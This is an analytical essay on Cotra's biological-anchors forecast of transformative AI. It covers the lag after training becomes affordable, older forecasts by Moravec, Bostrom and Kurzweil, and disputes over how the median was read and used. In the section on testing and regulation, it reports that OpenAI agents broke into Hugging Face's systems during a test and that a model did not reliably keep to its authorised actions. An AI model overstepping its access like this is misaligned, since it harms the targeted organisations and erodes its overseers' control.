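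A broader path is more likely to work, but it is harder to estimate how much compute it would need. Cotra calculated her central figures for particular kinds of network learning from particular kinds of data. The further the successful method departs from those, the less reason there is to think that 10^34 or 10^35 FLOP would be enough for it. Yudkowsky's second objection does affect the bound here. Karnofsky can defend the path by allowing decades of invention, but he then has to rely on judgement to say that the invention will make the method need less compute than Cotra estimated, rather than more.

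Someone who expects some kind of neural network to be enough for TAI can still treat roughly the middle of the century as a soft upper bound, provided that computation keeps getting cheaper and the lag is short. Someone who expects TAI to need an entirely different approach can rely only on the evolution estimate, which gives about even odds by 2100 and may itself be too low.

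## What lies between affording the training and having transformative AI?

A company that can pay for the computation still has to collect data, find a training method that works and test the result, all of which adds to the lag. Other developments shorten it, and a cheap enough alternative could produce TAI before anyone can afford Cotra's single enormous model. Nobody has measured the lag for TAI, so the available evidence comes from studying the obstacles and from older cases in which the hardware was ready before the software.

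### Committing the money

Cotra's definition of affordability already requires someone willing to pay for the training, so reluctance to spend should delay the affordability date and leave the lag unchanged. In practice, it is hard to know who would be willing. Cotra told Filan that if a transformative model had cost $1 million to train, somebody would very likely have trained one already, but if it had cost $30 billion, she would not have been surprised whether or not somebody had.

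For decades, AI researchers used much weaker computers than the best that existed. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, calculated that general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). Computers became cheaper, but AI funding shrank and the field spread it over more and smaller machines. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked why researchers had not concentrated their computing power in fewer hands. Moravec replied that all the money the field had spent on computers over decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer, and that nearly all supercomputers were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes.

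Moravec thought that supercomputers would be more than powerful enough to match the brain by about 2008, but that nobody would tie up a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He expected AI to wait until computers as powerful as the brain cost about $1,000, in the 2020s. The hardware requirement was the same, but waiting for the price to fall put his date for AI roughly 20 years later. Such a delay is less likely now that AI companies buy enormous clusters of chips specifically for training.

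### Data and environments for long tasks

Some tasks are easy to practise. A program that learns Go can play millions of games against itself, and a computer can score each one immediately. Training self-driving cars is harder because simulations of driving are imperfect. Developers need fleets on real roads and people to judge what the cars did.

Long tasks add a further delay because part of the training has to happen in sequence. Cotra's example of a highly parallel run still needed 1,000 sequential steps. Suppose a transformative model needs the same number. If each data point takes nine hours, as in the medium-horizon anchor, the steps take about a year at human speed, or five weeks if the model works ten times faster than a person. If each data point takes a year, the steps take a thousand years at human speed, or a century at ten times that speed. A faster model also helps little when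 each attempt has to wait for a laboratory experiment or a customer's decision.

Developers can shorten the wait by rewarding progress along the way. In Cotra's example, a model has to walk to the kitchen, put on a pot of coffee, wait for it to boil and pour a cup. A developer can reward each correct step without waiting for the finished cup. This is much harder in scientific research, where people often can't tell which early steps were right.

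Two commenters on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* disagreed about whether money would solve a shortage of training data. The first thought that data and environments might be a bigger bottleneck than computation, and that GPT-3's developers had been lucky because a model that predicts the next word can learn from text people have already written. The other replied that a company spending $10 billion on computation could spend a tenth as much on data, enough to pay 2,000 trained professionals $100,000 a year for five years. The first answered that the datasets people are used to buying, such as translations, are the ones that were easy to create.

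There is a good case that money can solve the problem when experts can demonstrate a task or a program can check the answer. Mathematics and programming fit this description, and developers have used both heavily for reinforcement learning since about 2024. The case is weaker for a task like choosing a research direction, where it may take years to find out whether the choice was right. Even if money solves the problem, the five years of work count towards the lag unless the company starts before it can afford the training run.

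### Research and trial runs

Moravec sent Hanson a simple model with no lag between having fast enough hardware and having human-level AI, which needs 100 million MIPS. A researcher's workstation costs $100,000 a year and provides 100 MIPS in the first year. The price of computing power halves every year. A thousand researchers, each with a workstation, produce AI in year 20, as soon as their machines are fast enough. If the same money instead pays for ten researchers with a $10 million machine each, the hardware is ready in year 14.

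Moravec doubted that the ten researchers would succeed, because he thought progress took more trial and error than ten people could do in 14 years. Hanson pointed out that the model needed a rule for how quickly a given number of researchers with given machines make discoveries. He added that if more researchers always meant proportionally faster progress, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people once the hardware became cheap enough.

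That plan would fail because researchers have to learn from one experiment before they can design the next. For the same reason, a project that has just become able to afford an enormous run faces a delay. However, companies train smaller models while they wait for prices to fall, and they learn something from each run that helps with the next. A project that reaches the affordability date after decades of such practice should have much less left to learn than one that starts from nothing.

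### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess gives a rough idea of how far software can fall behind hardware. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by hippke, examines how well ordinary computers of the 1990s could have played with better software. "Hardware overhang" means that enough computation is available but the algorithms don't use it well.

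Hippke had Stockfish 8, a chess program released in 2016, play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs. To imitate slower computers, Hippke reduced the number of positions that Stockfish could examine. The results suggested that it would have played at Kasparov's level on a desktop computer with a 100 MHz 486 chip, which came out in 1994.

Hippke revised this in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), using direct measurements of Stockfish's speed on old chips, and estimated that a good home computer of 1997 could have run Stockfish at Kasparov's level. PC chess programs did not reach that level until about 2006, so software on ordinary computers was about nine years behind what the hardware allowed. Hippke's original post had estimated the maximum gap at two to three orders of magnitude of computation.

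*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* also reports the reverse test, in which Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, played 1,000 games against Stockfish on a modern computer and lost them all. This confirms that better hardware cannot always make up for old software. It doesn't show how large the difference is, because a program that loses every game could be slightly or far too weak to win one.

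Nine years is a poor estimate of the lag for TAI, though, partly for technical reasons. Hippke's tests gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which almost no computer of the 486 era had. They also left out the computation that went into developing the program. Stockfish's developers test their changes by having it play thousands of fast games, which programmers in 1997 would have had to do on the machines of the time. The experiment therefore suggests that a home computer could have run Stockfish, but not that anyone could have found the program at the time. Cotra's forecast already includes the computation needed to find a program for TAI.

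Chess programs that use neural networks also adapt less well to old computers. Hippke found that one of them, Leela Chess Zero, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish to play at the same level on a slow machine. TAI will probably depend on neural networks, so the Stockfish results may overstate the gains from running better software on old hardware.

A computer did reach Kasparov's level in 1997, because IBM made up for weaker software with a supercomputer. The nine-year delay applied only to ordinary PCs. This somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that enough computation can compensate for missing insights, although chess is unusually well suited to brute force.

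### What GPT-3 could have cost earlier

OpenAI released GPT-3, a more recent case, in 2020 after a training run of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. At Cotra's price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the run cost about $3 million, when the largest technology companies held $50 billion or more in cash. If the price of computation had halved every two and a half years until then, the same run would have cost about $25 million in 2012 and $100 million in 2007, amounts that large companies could have paid.

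They would not have known what to do with the computation, because Google researchers only published the transformer, the type of neural network that GPT-3 uses, in 2017. On this view, GPT-3 arrived a decade or more after somebody could have paid to train it.

The lag almost disappears under Cotra's stricter definition, which is based on what a project would actually have spent. The most expensive run of 2019 cost about $1 million, so GPT-3 was at the limit of what anyone was paying. Nobody in 2012 had good reason to spend $25 million on training a model to predict text. A company that believed it could build TAI would have a much stronger incentive to spend the money early and to look for whatever else it needed.

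The calculation also assumes that GPT-3 is trained with the methods of 2020. With the methods of 2012, a comparable model would have needed far more computation, if it could have been trained at all. Cotra's forecast accounts for this kind of progress by reducing the training requirement as algorithms improve. Adding ten years to her date because of GPT-3 would therefore count some algorithmic progress twice.

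### Testing, regulation and the pauses of 2026

A company may also finish the research and still be unwilling or unable to proceed. Cotra mentioned robustness testing and regulation as likely short-term bottlenecks. For example, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

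More delays followed in September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training its latest models and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

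In these cases, the date did not depend on whether OpenAI could pay for the computation. The August delay lasted only weeks, which is trivial in a forecast that covers decades, but the September pause had no fixed end. A single company's pause also delays TAI only if no competitor is about to develop it first. A safety problem or law that affected every company could cause a much longer delay.

Shelving a release does not necessarily delay TAI. GPT-6.1 Astra existed even though its release was shelved, and a transformative model that its developer kept private would exist too. TAI would be delayed, however, if the problem that kept the model off the market also made it unfit for the work. For example, a bank or laboratory may not find it profitable to use a system that often exceeds its authority, however capable it is.

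### Slow adoption and running costs

Software passes Cotra's growth test if it would speed up the economy enough once people used it wherever that was profitable. Suppose a company finishes such a system in 2040, but hospitals, courts and factories take 15 years to adopt it. By this test, TAI arrives in 2040, even though the growth comes later. Slow adoption matters a great deal for forecasting growth or unemployment, but it isn't part of the lag between affording the training and having TAI.

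Even after a model is trained, it can be used profitably only if running it costs less than its work is worth. Cotra assumed a transformative model would run at about 10^16 FLOP/s, so an hour of its work takes 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP. At her prices, this would cost about $360 in 2020, $90 in 2025 and less than $6 in 2035. On these assumptions, running the model would be cheap by the time training becomes affordable under most of her anchors.

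A different estimate of the brain's computation changes the result completely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put it at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. At Cotra's 2035 price, an hour of that much computation would cost between $56,000 and $560,000. But a model that needs this much computation to run would also cost far more to train, so most of the delay would already be included in a later date for when training becomes affordable.

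### What shortens the gap

TAI can arrive before the affordability date, because that date applies only to training a single big model. Suppose Cotra's single model becomes affordable in 2035, but several specialised systems could together have the same economic effect with a thousandth of the computation. On Cotra's trends, the specialised systems become affordable about eight years earlier, in 2027. If they take six years to develop, TAI arrives in 2033, two years before the single model becomes affordable.

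Specialised products could also shorten the lag on the big model path. Karnofsky expected AI companies to learn from these products what was stopping their systems from doing broader work. The companies could then start on those problems, with revenue to pay for the research, long before they could afford the largest training run.

AI systems may do some of that research themselves. Suppose a six-year lag consists of four years of research and two years of waiting for data, tests and permission. If AI makes the research ten times faster, it takes about five months, but the total lag is still almost two and a half years. Faster research helps most when little of the lag comes from laboratories, regulators or the computers themselves.

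Karnofsky also argued that plentiful computation would create a strong incentive to remove other obstacles. He expected the coming century to start with too little computation to run a brain-sized model and end with as much as even cautious estimates require. If data or algorithms then became the bottleneck, companies would have decades and a great deal of money to spend on them.

Moravec's history of the chip industry gives an example of this. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers warned that chip components could not get much smaller. Solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, and manufacturers paid to develop them once the need became urgent. Moravec concluded that "where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way".

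That is too strong as a general rule. Chipmakers had a clear goal and could measure how close they were. Hanson noted that many AI researchers had deliberately avoided problems such as chess and speech recognition, where more computing power obviously helped, and worked on problems they thought were limited by how much their programs knew. An incentive may achieve little if nobody can tell whether an experiment has brought them closer to a solution.

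### How earlier forecasters allowed for software

Forecasters before Cotra usually asked when a computer would match the brain, then made some allowance for the software. Moravec is the best documented because he explained his own changes of mind. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already fast enough and that the entire delay came from software, because the field still needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec took almost the opposite view and treated computing power as the main constraint.

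In 1974, Moravec estimated that the brain performed a trillion operations per second. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer that fast in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, and that researchers could use the growing machine to develop the algorithms. By the end of the 1970s, he thought it would take about 20 years and require the kind of effort that weapons laboratories received. For his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he raised the requirement to ten trillion operations per second and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. Ten years later, he raised it to a hundred trillion and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2030.

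Over this period, the requirement rose a hundredfold and the date moved by more than 40 years. Much of the change came about because Moravec first assumed a national project worth billions and later assumed a machine that an ordinary person could buy.

Moravec's 1988 book forecast humanlike performance in $10,000 personal computers in forty years, or about 2028, as he described it in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998). The usual account, which Yudkowsky gives, is that Moravec predicted strong AI for about 2010, but that was when the book expected a $10 million supercomputer to be fast enough. His supercomputer date was accurate, and he did not clearly predict that strong AI would arrive in 2010. Karnofsky, who took the forecast to be 2010 to 2020, still thought it was impressive for a prediction made decades ahead about a technology with no roadmap, and a date of 2028 would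 strengthen his point.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued separately for when the software would be ready. He expected hardware to match the brain between 2004 and 2024, depending on how much computation the brain turned out to need. He thought neuroscientists might understand the brain's basic principles within about 15 years, and programmers could then copy them. He saw a case for superhuman AI by 2033, at least nine years after the hardware. When a critic accused him of treating processing power as a measure of intelligence, Bostrom replied in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* that he had used it only to estimate the hardware needed, and that intelligence would also depend on the software.

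Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, also forecast software separately from hardware. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he expected supercomputers to match the brain by about 2010 and personal computers to do so by about 2020. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and a machine that could pass for human in conversation by 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on his blog at the end of 2011 that human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, with a mean date of 2028. He gave a single distribution for arrival, which already includes any allowance for software.

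Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018) made the largest explicit allowance for a delay. It predicted that almost any AI researcher would be able to afford a computer with human-level power in about a decade, but that true AI would arrive only in two or three decades. The argument was that software research would grow enormously once tens of thousands of researchers had such machines, instead of one or two hundred with gigantic budgets.

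| Forecast | Hardware matches the brain | Allowance for software | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputer by 2010, personal computer by 2020 to 2030 | None after the personal computer | About 2028 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Supercomputer by about 2008, $1,000 computer in the 2020s | About 20 years until machines have every human skill | By about 2048 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 2004 to 2024 | At least 9 years | By 2033 |
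| Kurzweil, 2005 | Supercomputer by about 2010, personal computer by about 2020 | About 5 years for the software, then a few more | 2029 |
| Legg, 2011 | Not separate | Not separate | Most likely 2025, mean 2028 |
| Mother Jones, 2018 | About 2028 | 10 to 20 years | 2038 to 2048 |

In 1998, Moravec expected machines to overtake people at everything, including social interaction, within half a century. The 20 years in his forecast are the difference between his date for sufficient hardware and the end of that half century. He did not call them an allowance for software.

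The lag in these forecasts depends on whose hardware it is measured from. In Kurzweil's forecast, a powerful enough personal computer comes nine years before the arrival date, and a powerful enough supercomputer 19 years before it. Cotra started from the best-funded project in the world, so her date corresponds to the supercomputer. If progress depends on thousands of ordinary research groups, as Mother Jones suggested, the lag could be long. Suppose an ordinary group can spend a hundredth as much as the leader. If the price of compute halves every two and a half years and better algorithms halve the amount required every three, the group can do what the leader did about nine years later.

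None of these allowances can be added to Cotra's date in full, because they had to cover the whole search for the right program, and Cotra already counted much of that search as training. Deducting that part would leave a shorter lag, but nobody has worked out how much shorter.

### Ten steps multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered their essay in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. They broke the route to what they call transformative AGI into ten steps and estimated the probability of each one, assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded:

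| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
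| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten together | 0.4% |

Their target is much more demanding than Cotra's. They require AI to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and companies to have deployed it at scale by 2043. Cotra's definition requires a model that can do remote work, but not that anyone has deployed it. Removing the steps for robots and for chips and power raises the product of the probabilities to 1.4%.

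Most of what remains comes from the running cost, which becomes a serious obstacle under their assumption that the brain performs at least 100,000 times as many operations per second as Cotra's central estimate. If that step were certain, the product would be 9%. A large part of the disagreement is therefore about computation rather than lag. The last five steps are closer to the events Cotra left out when she assumed business as usual. Together, those steps give a 38% chance that nothing derails progress before 2043.

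The usual objection is that multiplying the probabilities of so many steps exaggerates the difficulty. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this, writing that "any framework that multiplies ten probabilities together is almost fated to produce low odds". They replied that their steps were general enough to cover many kinds of AI and that they had adjusted each step's probability to assume the earlier steps had succeeded. For example, they assumed that a world with AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do today, but would also have a higher risk of war.

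This answers the simplest version of the objection, but good results in one area can also make up for poor results in another. Suppose that success depends on total progress in five areas, each with an even chance of doing better than average. The chance that all five do so is one in 32, or about 3%, but the chance that the total is better than average is still 50%. Similarly, very efficient algorithms would reduce the need for cheaper chips and more factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for some of this in their estimate of running costs by giving a wide range for how much computation AGI needs.

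Success at one step may also make later steps easier. AI that is good at research could help design robots, chips and better training methods, even if it could not yet do most other jobs. Suppose this raised the probability of fast learning to 80%, of low running costs to 50%, and of robots and mass production to 80% each. With the other steps unchanged, the product of all the probabilities would be almost 6%, more than fourteen times the original figure. These probabilities are invented, but they show how much the result depends on whether the steps are linked in this way.

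In a product of probabilities like this one, any delay past the deadline also counts as a failure. If the robots were ready in 2044, that step would count as failed in the 2043 forecast, just as if nobody ever built them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected transformative AGI to be substantially more likely after 2043, so someone could accept their 0.4% and still expect the lag to end within a few years of that date.

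## How have readers misread the median?

The median forecast gives even odds that by 2052 some project could and would pay for the computation to train a single transformative model. People who repeat it usually shorten it to something like "AGI by 2050", which can change the event, the definition or the degree of confidence.

### An affordability date reported as an arrival date

In his 2022 review in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that Cotra's report "finds" a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. His account of the method includes no lag between training becoming affordable and human-level AI arriving. Once training falls to a price somebody is willing to pay, he writes, they will buy human-level AI, "and then that will be the year human-level AI happens". A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, a December 2025 discussion on LessWrong, summarised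 Cotra's idea the same way: "TAI is created once someone spends enough compute."

The calculation covers only buying the computation, and Cotra used her judgement to turn the result into an estimate of when transformative AI will arrive. Alexander explains in the same review that she saw reasons to treat the single training run as an upper bound and others to treat it as a lower bound, and that she compromised. So "50% by 2052" is a fair account of what Cotra believed, but the word "finds" makes her judgement sound like a result of the calculation.

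Karnofsky's summary for lay readers made the mistake easy. He introduced the research as an attempt to forecast "the year by which transformative AI will be developed". He then explained that the method estimates when training will be cheap enough for somebody to do it, and warned that it assumes computing power is the bottleneck. But in his conclusions he gave the results simply as probabilities of transformative AI. Cotra also described her work as a forecast of transformative AI in its title, so the misreading is understandable.

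Treating the probability that compute suffices as the probability that TAI has arrived does little harm at the median, where Cotra thought the two were about the same. It matters more in the early years. Someone who repeats "a 10% chance of TAI by 2031" is quoting the part of the curve that she thought was most likely to overstate the chance of arrival.

### The median taken for the most likely year, or for a deadline

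Half of the probability lies before the median, but the median year itself may be quite unlikely. A LessWrong commenter who looked at Cotra's results year by year found that the most likely years for the computation to become affordable were 2038 to 2045, about a decade before the median. Each of those years had a probability of a little over 2%. Between 2050 and 2100, the cumulative probability rises by only about 0.6 percentage points a year.

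The commenter objected to calling Cotra's forecast a "doctrine" and compared the forecast to a life expectancy. In 1990, a 52-year-old American woman could expect to live about 30 more years, to 2020, but 5% of such women had died by 2005. Nobody would call her insurance company's estimate a doctrine that she would die in 2020.

The comparison understates how uncertain Cotra was. By 2005, halfway to the median, 5% of the women had died. Cotra's curve reaches about 20% by 2036, halfway from 2020 to her median. All the women will eventually die, but her curve is still below 80% in 2100.

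Another commenter made the opposite mistake and treated the forecast as a deadline. This person understood that the method was supposed to give an upper bound and concluded that "we have quite likely at most until 2048". But Cotra's curve gives less than a 50% chance that the computation will even be affordable by then.

The phrase "soft upper bound" encourages this error, as does the title of Karnofsky's post arguing that the method is about bounding. But the bound depends on the affordability date, and the median is only the year by which there is an even chance that this date has passed. A reader who wants a date by which TAI is "quite likely" has to look much further along the curve or be confident that a cheaper route will succeed.

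Yudkowsky, the forecast's best-known critic, made neither mistake. He described the estimate as having "very wide credible intervals around both sides".

### Transformative AI read as AGI

Many summaries replace TAI with a more familiar term. Alexander wrote that Open Philanthropy had asked Cotra when "human-level AI" would arrive, though he also explained her definition and thought TAI would probably have to be about as smart as a human. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) wrote that Cotra's estimate "put median timelines to AGI at 30 years later".

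Matthew Barnett, who had helped develop the Direct Approach to forecasting, replied to Yudkowsky on 25 December 2025 by quoting Cotra's definition of transformative AI (TAI). During the Industrial Revolution, growth in world output rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850. Under her definition, TAI would have to make growth ten times faster again, enough to more than double the world economy within four years. Cotra called this "a very extreme standard", since most economists consider even 6% growth implausible this century.

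Barnett thought a median of about 2050 was still reasonable for transformative AI (TAI), and that nothing had yet falsified Cotra's dates. His own median was around 2045. Someone can expect AGI within a few years and still accept Cotra's median for TAI, if they think AGI would not make the economy grow ten times faster.

Barnett is right about the definition, but that only partly defends the forecast. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a model that could do any remote job about as well and as cheaply as a person, which is close to what many people mean by AGI. She thought such a model would be enough for TAI, but she did not calculate the compute needed for faster growth itself.

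Suppose a company builds such a model in 2032, but shortages of energy and factories would keep growth below 8% however widely people used it. TAI would not have arrived by Cotra's test, so a median of 2050 could still prove accurate. But the model whose training compute she estimated would exist 18 years before her median, and she would have been wrong to think it was enough for TAI. People who confuse TAI with AGI misstate her question, but they describe that model fairly well.

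Other definitions move the date later. A LessWrong commenter guessed that Cotra's median of 2050 for transformative AI would have been about 2056 for an AI that could kill everyone and then run the economy by itself. Anyone who compares Cotra's median with another forecast needs to check whether both are for the same event.

### The median as an argument against shorter timelines

Some people value the median because it counters forecasts of AGI within a few years. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter listed several such forecasts, including Anthropic's expectation of a "country of geniuses in a data center" by early 2027 and the scenario *AI 2027*. The commenter wrote that if these prove much too early, Cotra's predictions "deserve credit for pushing against these voices".

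Yudkowsky thought forecasts like Cotra's had done harm in the same way. He imagined a passenger on a sinking ship shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats. As people begin to listen, somebody in a much more expensive suit stands up and announces that, according to expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of taking on enough water to sink as early as next week.

Karnofsky did not think the median could settle such an argument. He wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that it gives people no positive reason to abandon short timelines that they hold for unrelated reasons. But he said that Cotra's work had lengthened his own timelines, because he had given some weight to other biology-based arguments for early TAI and her analysis convinced him that they were weaker than he had thought.

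Cotra explained why matching the brain's speed is not enough for AGI, so the forecast is relevant to somebody who expects AGI by 2030 because computers will soon match the brain. It is much less relevant to somebody who expects it by then because AI agents are completing longer and longer programming tasks, since a calculation based on brains and chip prices gives no reason to think that trend will stop.

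The same spreadsheet can also support short timelines. Kokotajlo recalled changing each parameter to the value he thought most accurate and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if biological anchors could produce 2030 as easily as 2050, people should admit that "the intuition comes first". Kokotajlo agreed that intuition played a central part but disagreed that it came first, saying that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

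Yudkowsky's objection counts equally against using the framework to prove that TAI will come soon or that it will come late. Whether the forecast is 2030 or 2050 depends mostly on the training requirement, which nobody can measure. Quoting the median to somebody like Kokotajlo therefore only tells him that Cotra chose different numbers from his.

### Platt's Law

Some readers distrust the median because of its distance from 2020. Platt's Law, named after the writer Charles Platt, holds that people always forecast strong AI for about thirty years after the date of the forecast. Cotra's rounded median fits it exactly, and Yudkowsky used this against her in his 2021 dialogue. If forecasters always arrive at thirty years, the figure may reflect forecasters more than AI, because thirty years is soon enough to be interesting but far enough away that nobody expects to be proved wrong.

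Alexander had a similar worry, that everybody might be adjusting their assumptions until they get a respectable answer. Cotra's estimates of the training requirement were extremely uncertain, but four of her six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus had a median of 2052, the same as hers, and a survey of 352 AI experts had a median of 2062. The different methods could also agree because they are all finding the truth.

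The forecasts already described here and two others from 2017 allow a rough check. Those two are the survey of experts and an exercise that the philosopher Toby Ord ran with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and described in a reply to Yudkowsky. In Ord's exercise, eight people drew their probability curves for AGI without seeing each other's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079.

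| Forecast | Date given | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | about 2028 | 40 |
| Moravec, 1998 | by about 2048 | 50 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | by 2033 | 35 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 2029 | 24 |
| Legg, 2011 | 2028 (mean) | 17 |
| Survey of AI experts, 2017 | 2062 | 45 |
| Ord's exercise, 2017 | 2034 (middle of the medians) | 17 |
| Mother Jones, 2018 | 2038 to 2048 | 20 to 30 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 2052 | 32 |
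| Cotra, 2022 | 2040 | 18 |

The ten forecasts average about 30 years, as Platt's Law predicts. But they range from 17 to 50 years, and only three are within five years of 30 (counting Mother Jones as 25). They aren't a random sample, and they are for different things, including TAI, human-level AI and superhuman AI. They suggest that 30 years is a typical distance for such forecasts, but not that forecasters are unable to choose another.

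The more damaging part of Platt's Law is its implication that the forecast date keeps receding. Moravec's did between 1974 and 1998, but Cotra's moved earlier. The law would have put her 2022 forecast at about 2052, but she gave 2040, partly because she had lowered her threshold for what counts as TAI.

Karnofsky answered Yudkowsky by defending the track record of such forecasts, Moravec's in particular. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that biological forecasts always fail, but Cotra may still have chosen assumptions that led to a comfortable date. She had also checked her results against the survey of experts, so the agreement between the results and the survey is not fully independent. The best protection against Platt's Law is to examine her inputs one by one, because they can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the median.

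### The median as Open Philanthropy's settled position

Cotra wrote in 2020 that her conclusions did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, though Open Philanthropy may not have had one. It said it had designed its process to put "major weight on the views of individual leaders and program officers", and a staff member, lukeprog, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that "no single institutional view exists".

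Yudkowsky believes the median guided Open Philanthropy anyway. In December 2025 he claimed that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement had held badly mistaken beliefs about AI. He said these beliefs had controlled funding and that their holders had promoted them "at the expense of saner beliefs". His examples were Cotra's median and a report by Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that both were representative, and that views like these would affect whether the organisation funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

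He invited people to prove him wrong, but would only accept evidence that somebody who expected AI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such a view. He did not count letting employees disagree in discussions, or anything after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. He explained in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that ChatGPT had changed which opinions people could express without meeting contempt. He suspected that Open Philanthropy had chosen its opinions with such reactions in mind.

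The replies partly supported him on what the organisation believed. A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that a median of about 30 years was reasonable if one had to attribute a belief to the organisation around 2020, but said that this left out a great deal. Karnofsky, who oversaw the organisation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, had a later median of about 2060.

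Other evidence complicates this account. The CHAI researcher recalled that another Open Philanthropy report had given much later dates than Cotra's, while Tom Davidson's study of how quickly AI might take off had given much earlier ones. Davidson published two months after ChatGPT came out, but somebody who had worked on the engineering said that his basic model existed by December 2021, so he may not have been waiting until short timelines were respectable. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that in about 2017, close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff had expected AGI within 10 to 20 years.

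Some people deliberately kept some of these shorter forecasts private. According to a LessWrong commenter, about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy gave a confidential talk in 2018. The commenter said they took short timelines seriously but feared that saying so publicly would convince others that AI was important without convincing them that it was dangerous. If this account is accurate, it helps explain why insiders and outsiders remember the period so differently.

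The evidence on funding is mostly against Yudkowsky. One commenter estimated that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at earlier or more dangerous AI than the supposed house view implied. Many staff thought it was easier to make a difference if AI arrived soon, so they gave those scenarios extra attention. The commenter cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky said the 10% chance of TAI by 2036 was important to how highly he planned to prioritise AI risk. The post is stronger evidence than anyone's memory because he wrote it nearly ten years before the dispute.

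Karnofsky also replied that he had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten, five or three years left. A 10% to 50% probability of TAI by 2036 "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action". He compared himself to a trader, who can decide well whether to buy a stock and how to limit the risk without working out the full range of future prices. By 2025 he thought TAI would more likely than not arrive by about 2031, and he accepted that his old timelines might count as bad.

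He did not think shorter timelines would have led to better grants. As he remembered it, many people who expected AI soonest wanted more money for alignment research, less for policy work, and faster spending overall. He still thought following this advice would often have made things worse.

Yudkowsky answered that a funder's beliefs affect the work even when it pays for research on short timelines. He expected that if the funder told researchers that AI was probably decades away but that it would fund some papers just in case, the papers would do more harm than good, because of who would get the money and what they would learn to say. The CHAI researcher remembered an Open Philanthropy employee refusing to reveal a belief so that grantees would not copy it. So at least one person there took the problem seriously, but some grantees may still have guessed what the funder wanted to hear.

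Yudkowsky's claim that the 30-year median controlled funding seems wrong if it means that Open Philanthropy gave money as though AI were 30 years away. His narrower claim, that the people in charge had medians of about 30 years or more, has better support, since Karnofsky had one. A funder can hold such a median without funding as though AI were 30 years away, because a median doesn't determine how much probability falls in the early years. Cotra's curve reached 50% in 2052 and nearly 20% by 2036, and a funder could accept both numbers and still spend most of its money preparing for AI by 2036.

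### Caveats and authority

Cotra labelled her report a draft, described her uncertainty at length and published alternative versions of the forecast. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that this care can backfire, because a "huge careful Very Serious Report" full of alternative calculations would probably lead readers to treat the whole thing as more authoritative. He thought so much uncertainty was a reason to throw the calculation away. In 2025 he said he would probably not have objected if Open Philanthropy had labelled the report "Obviously wrong but maybe somebody builds on it someday".

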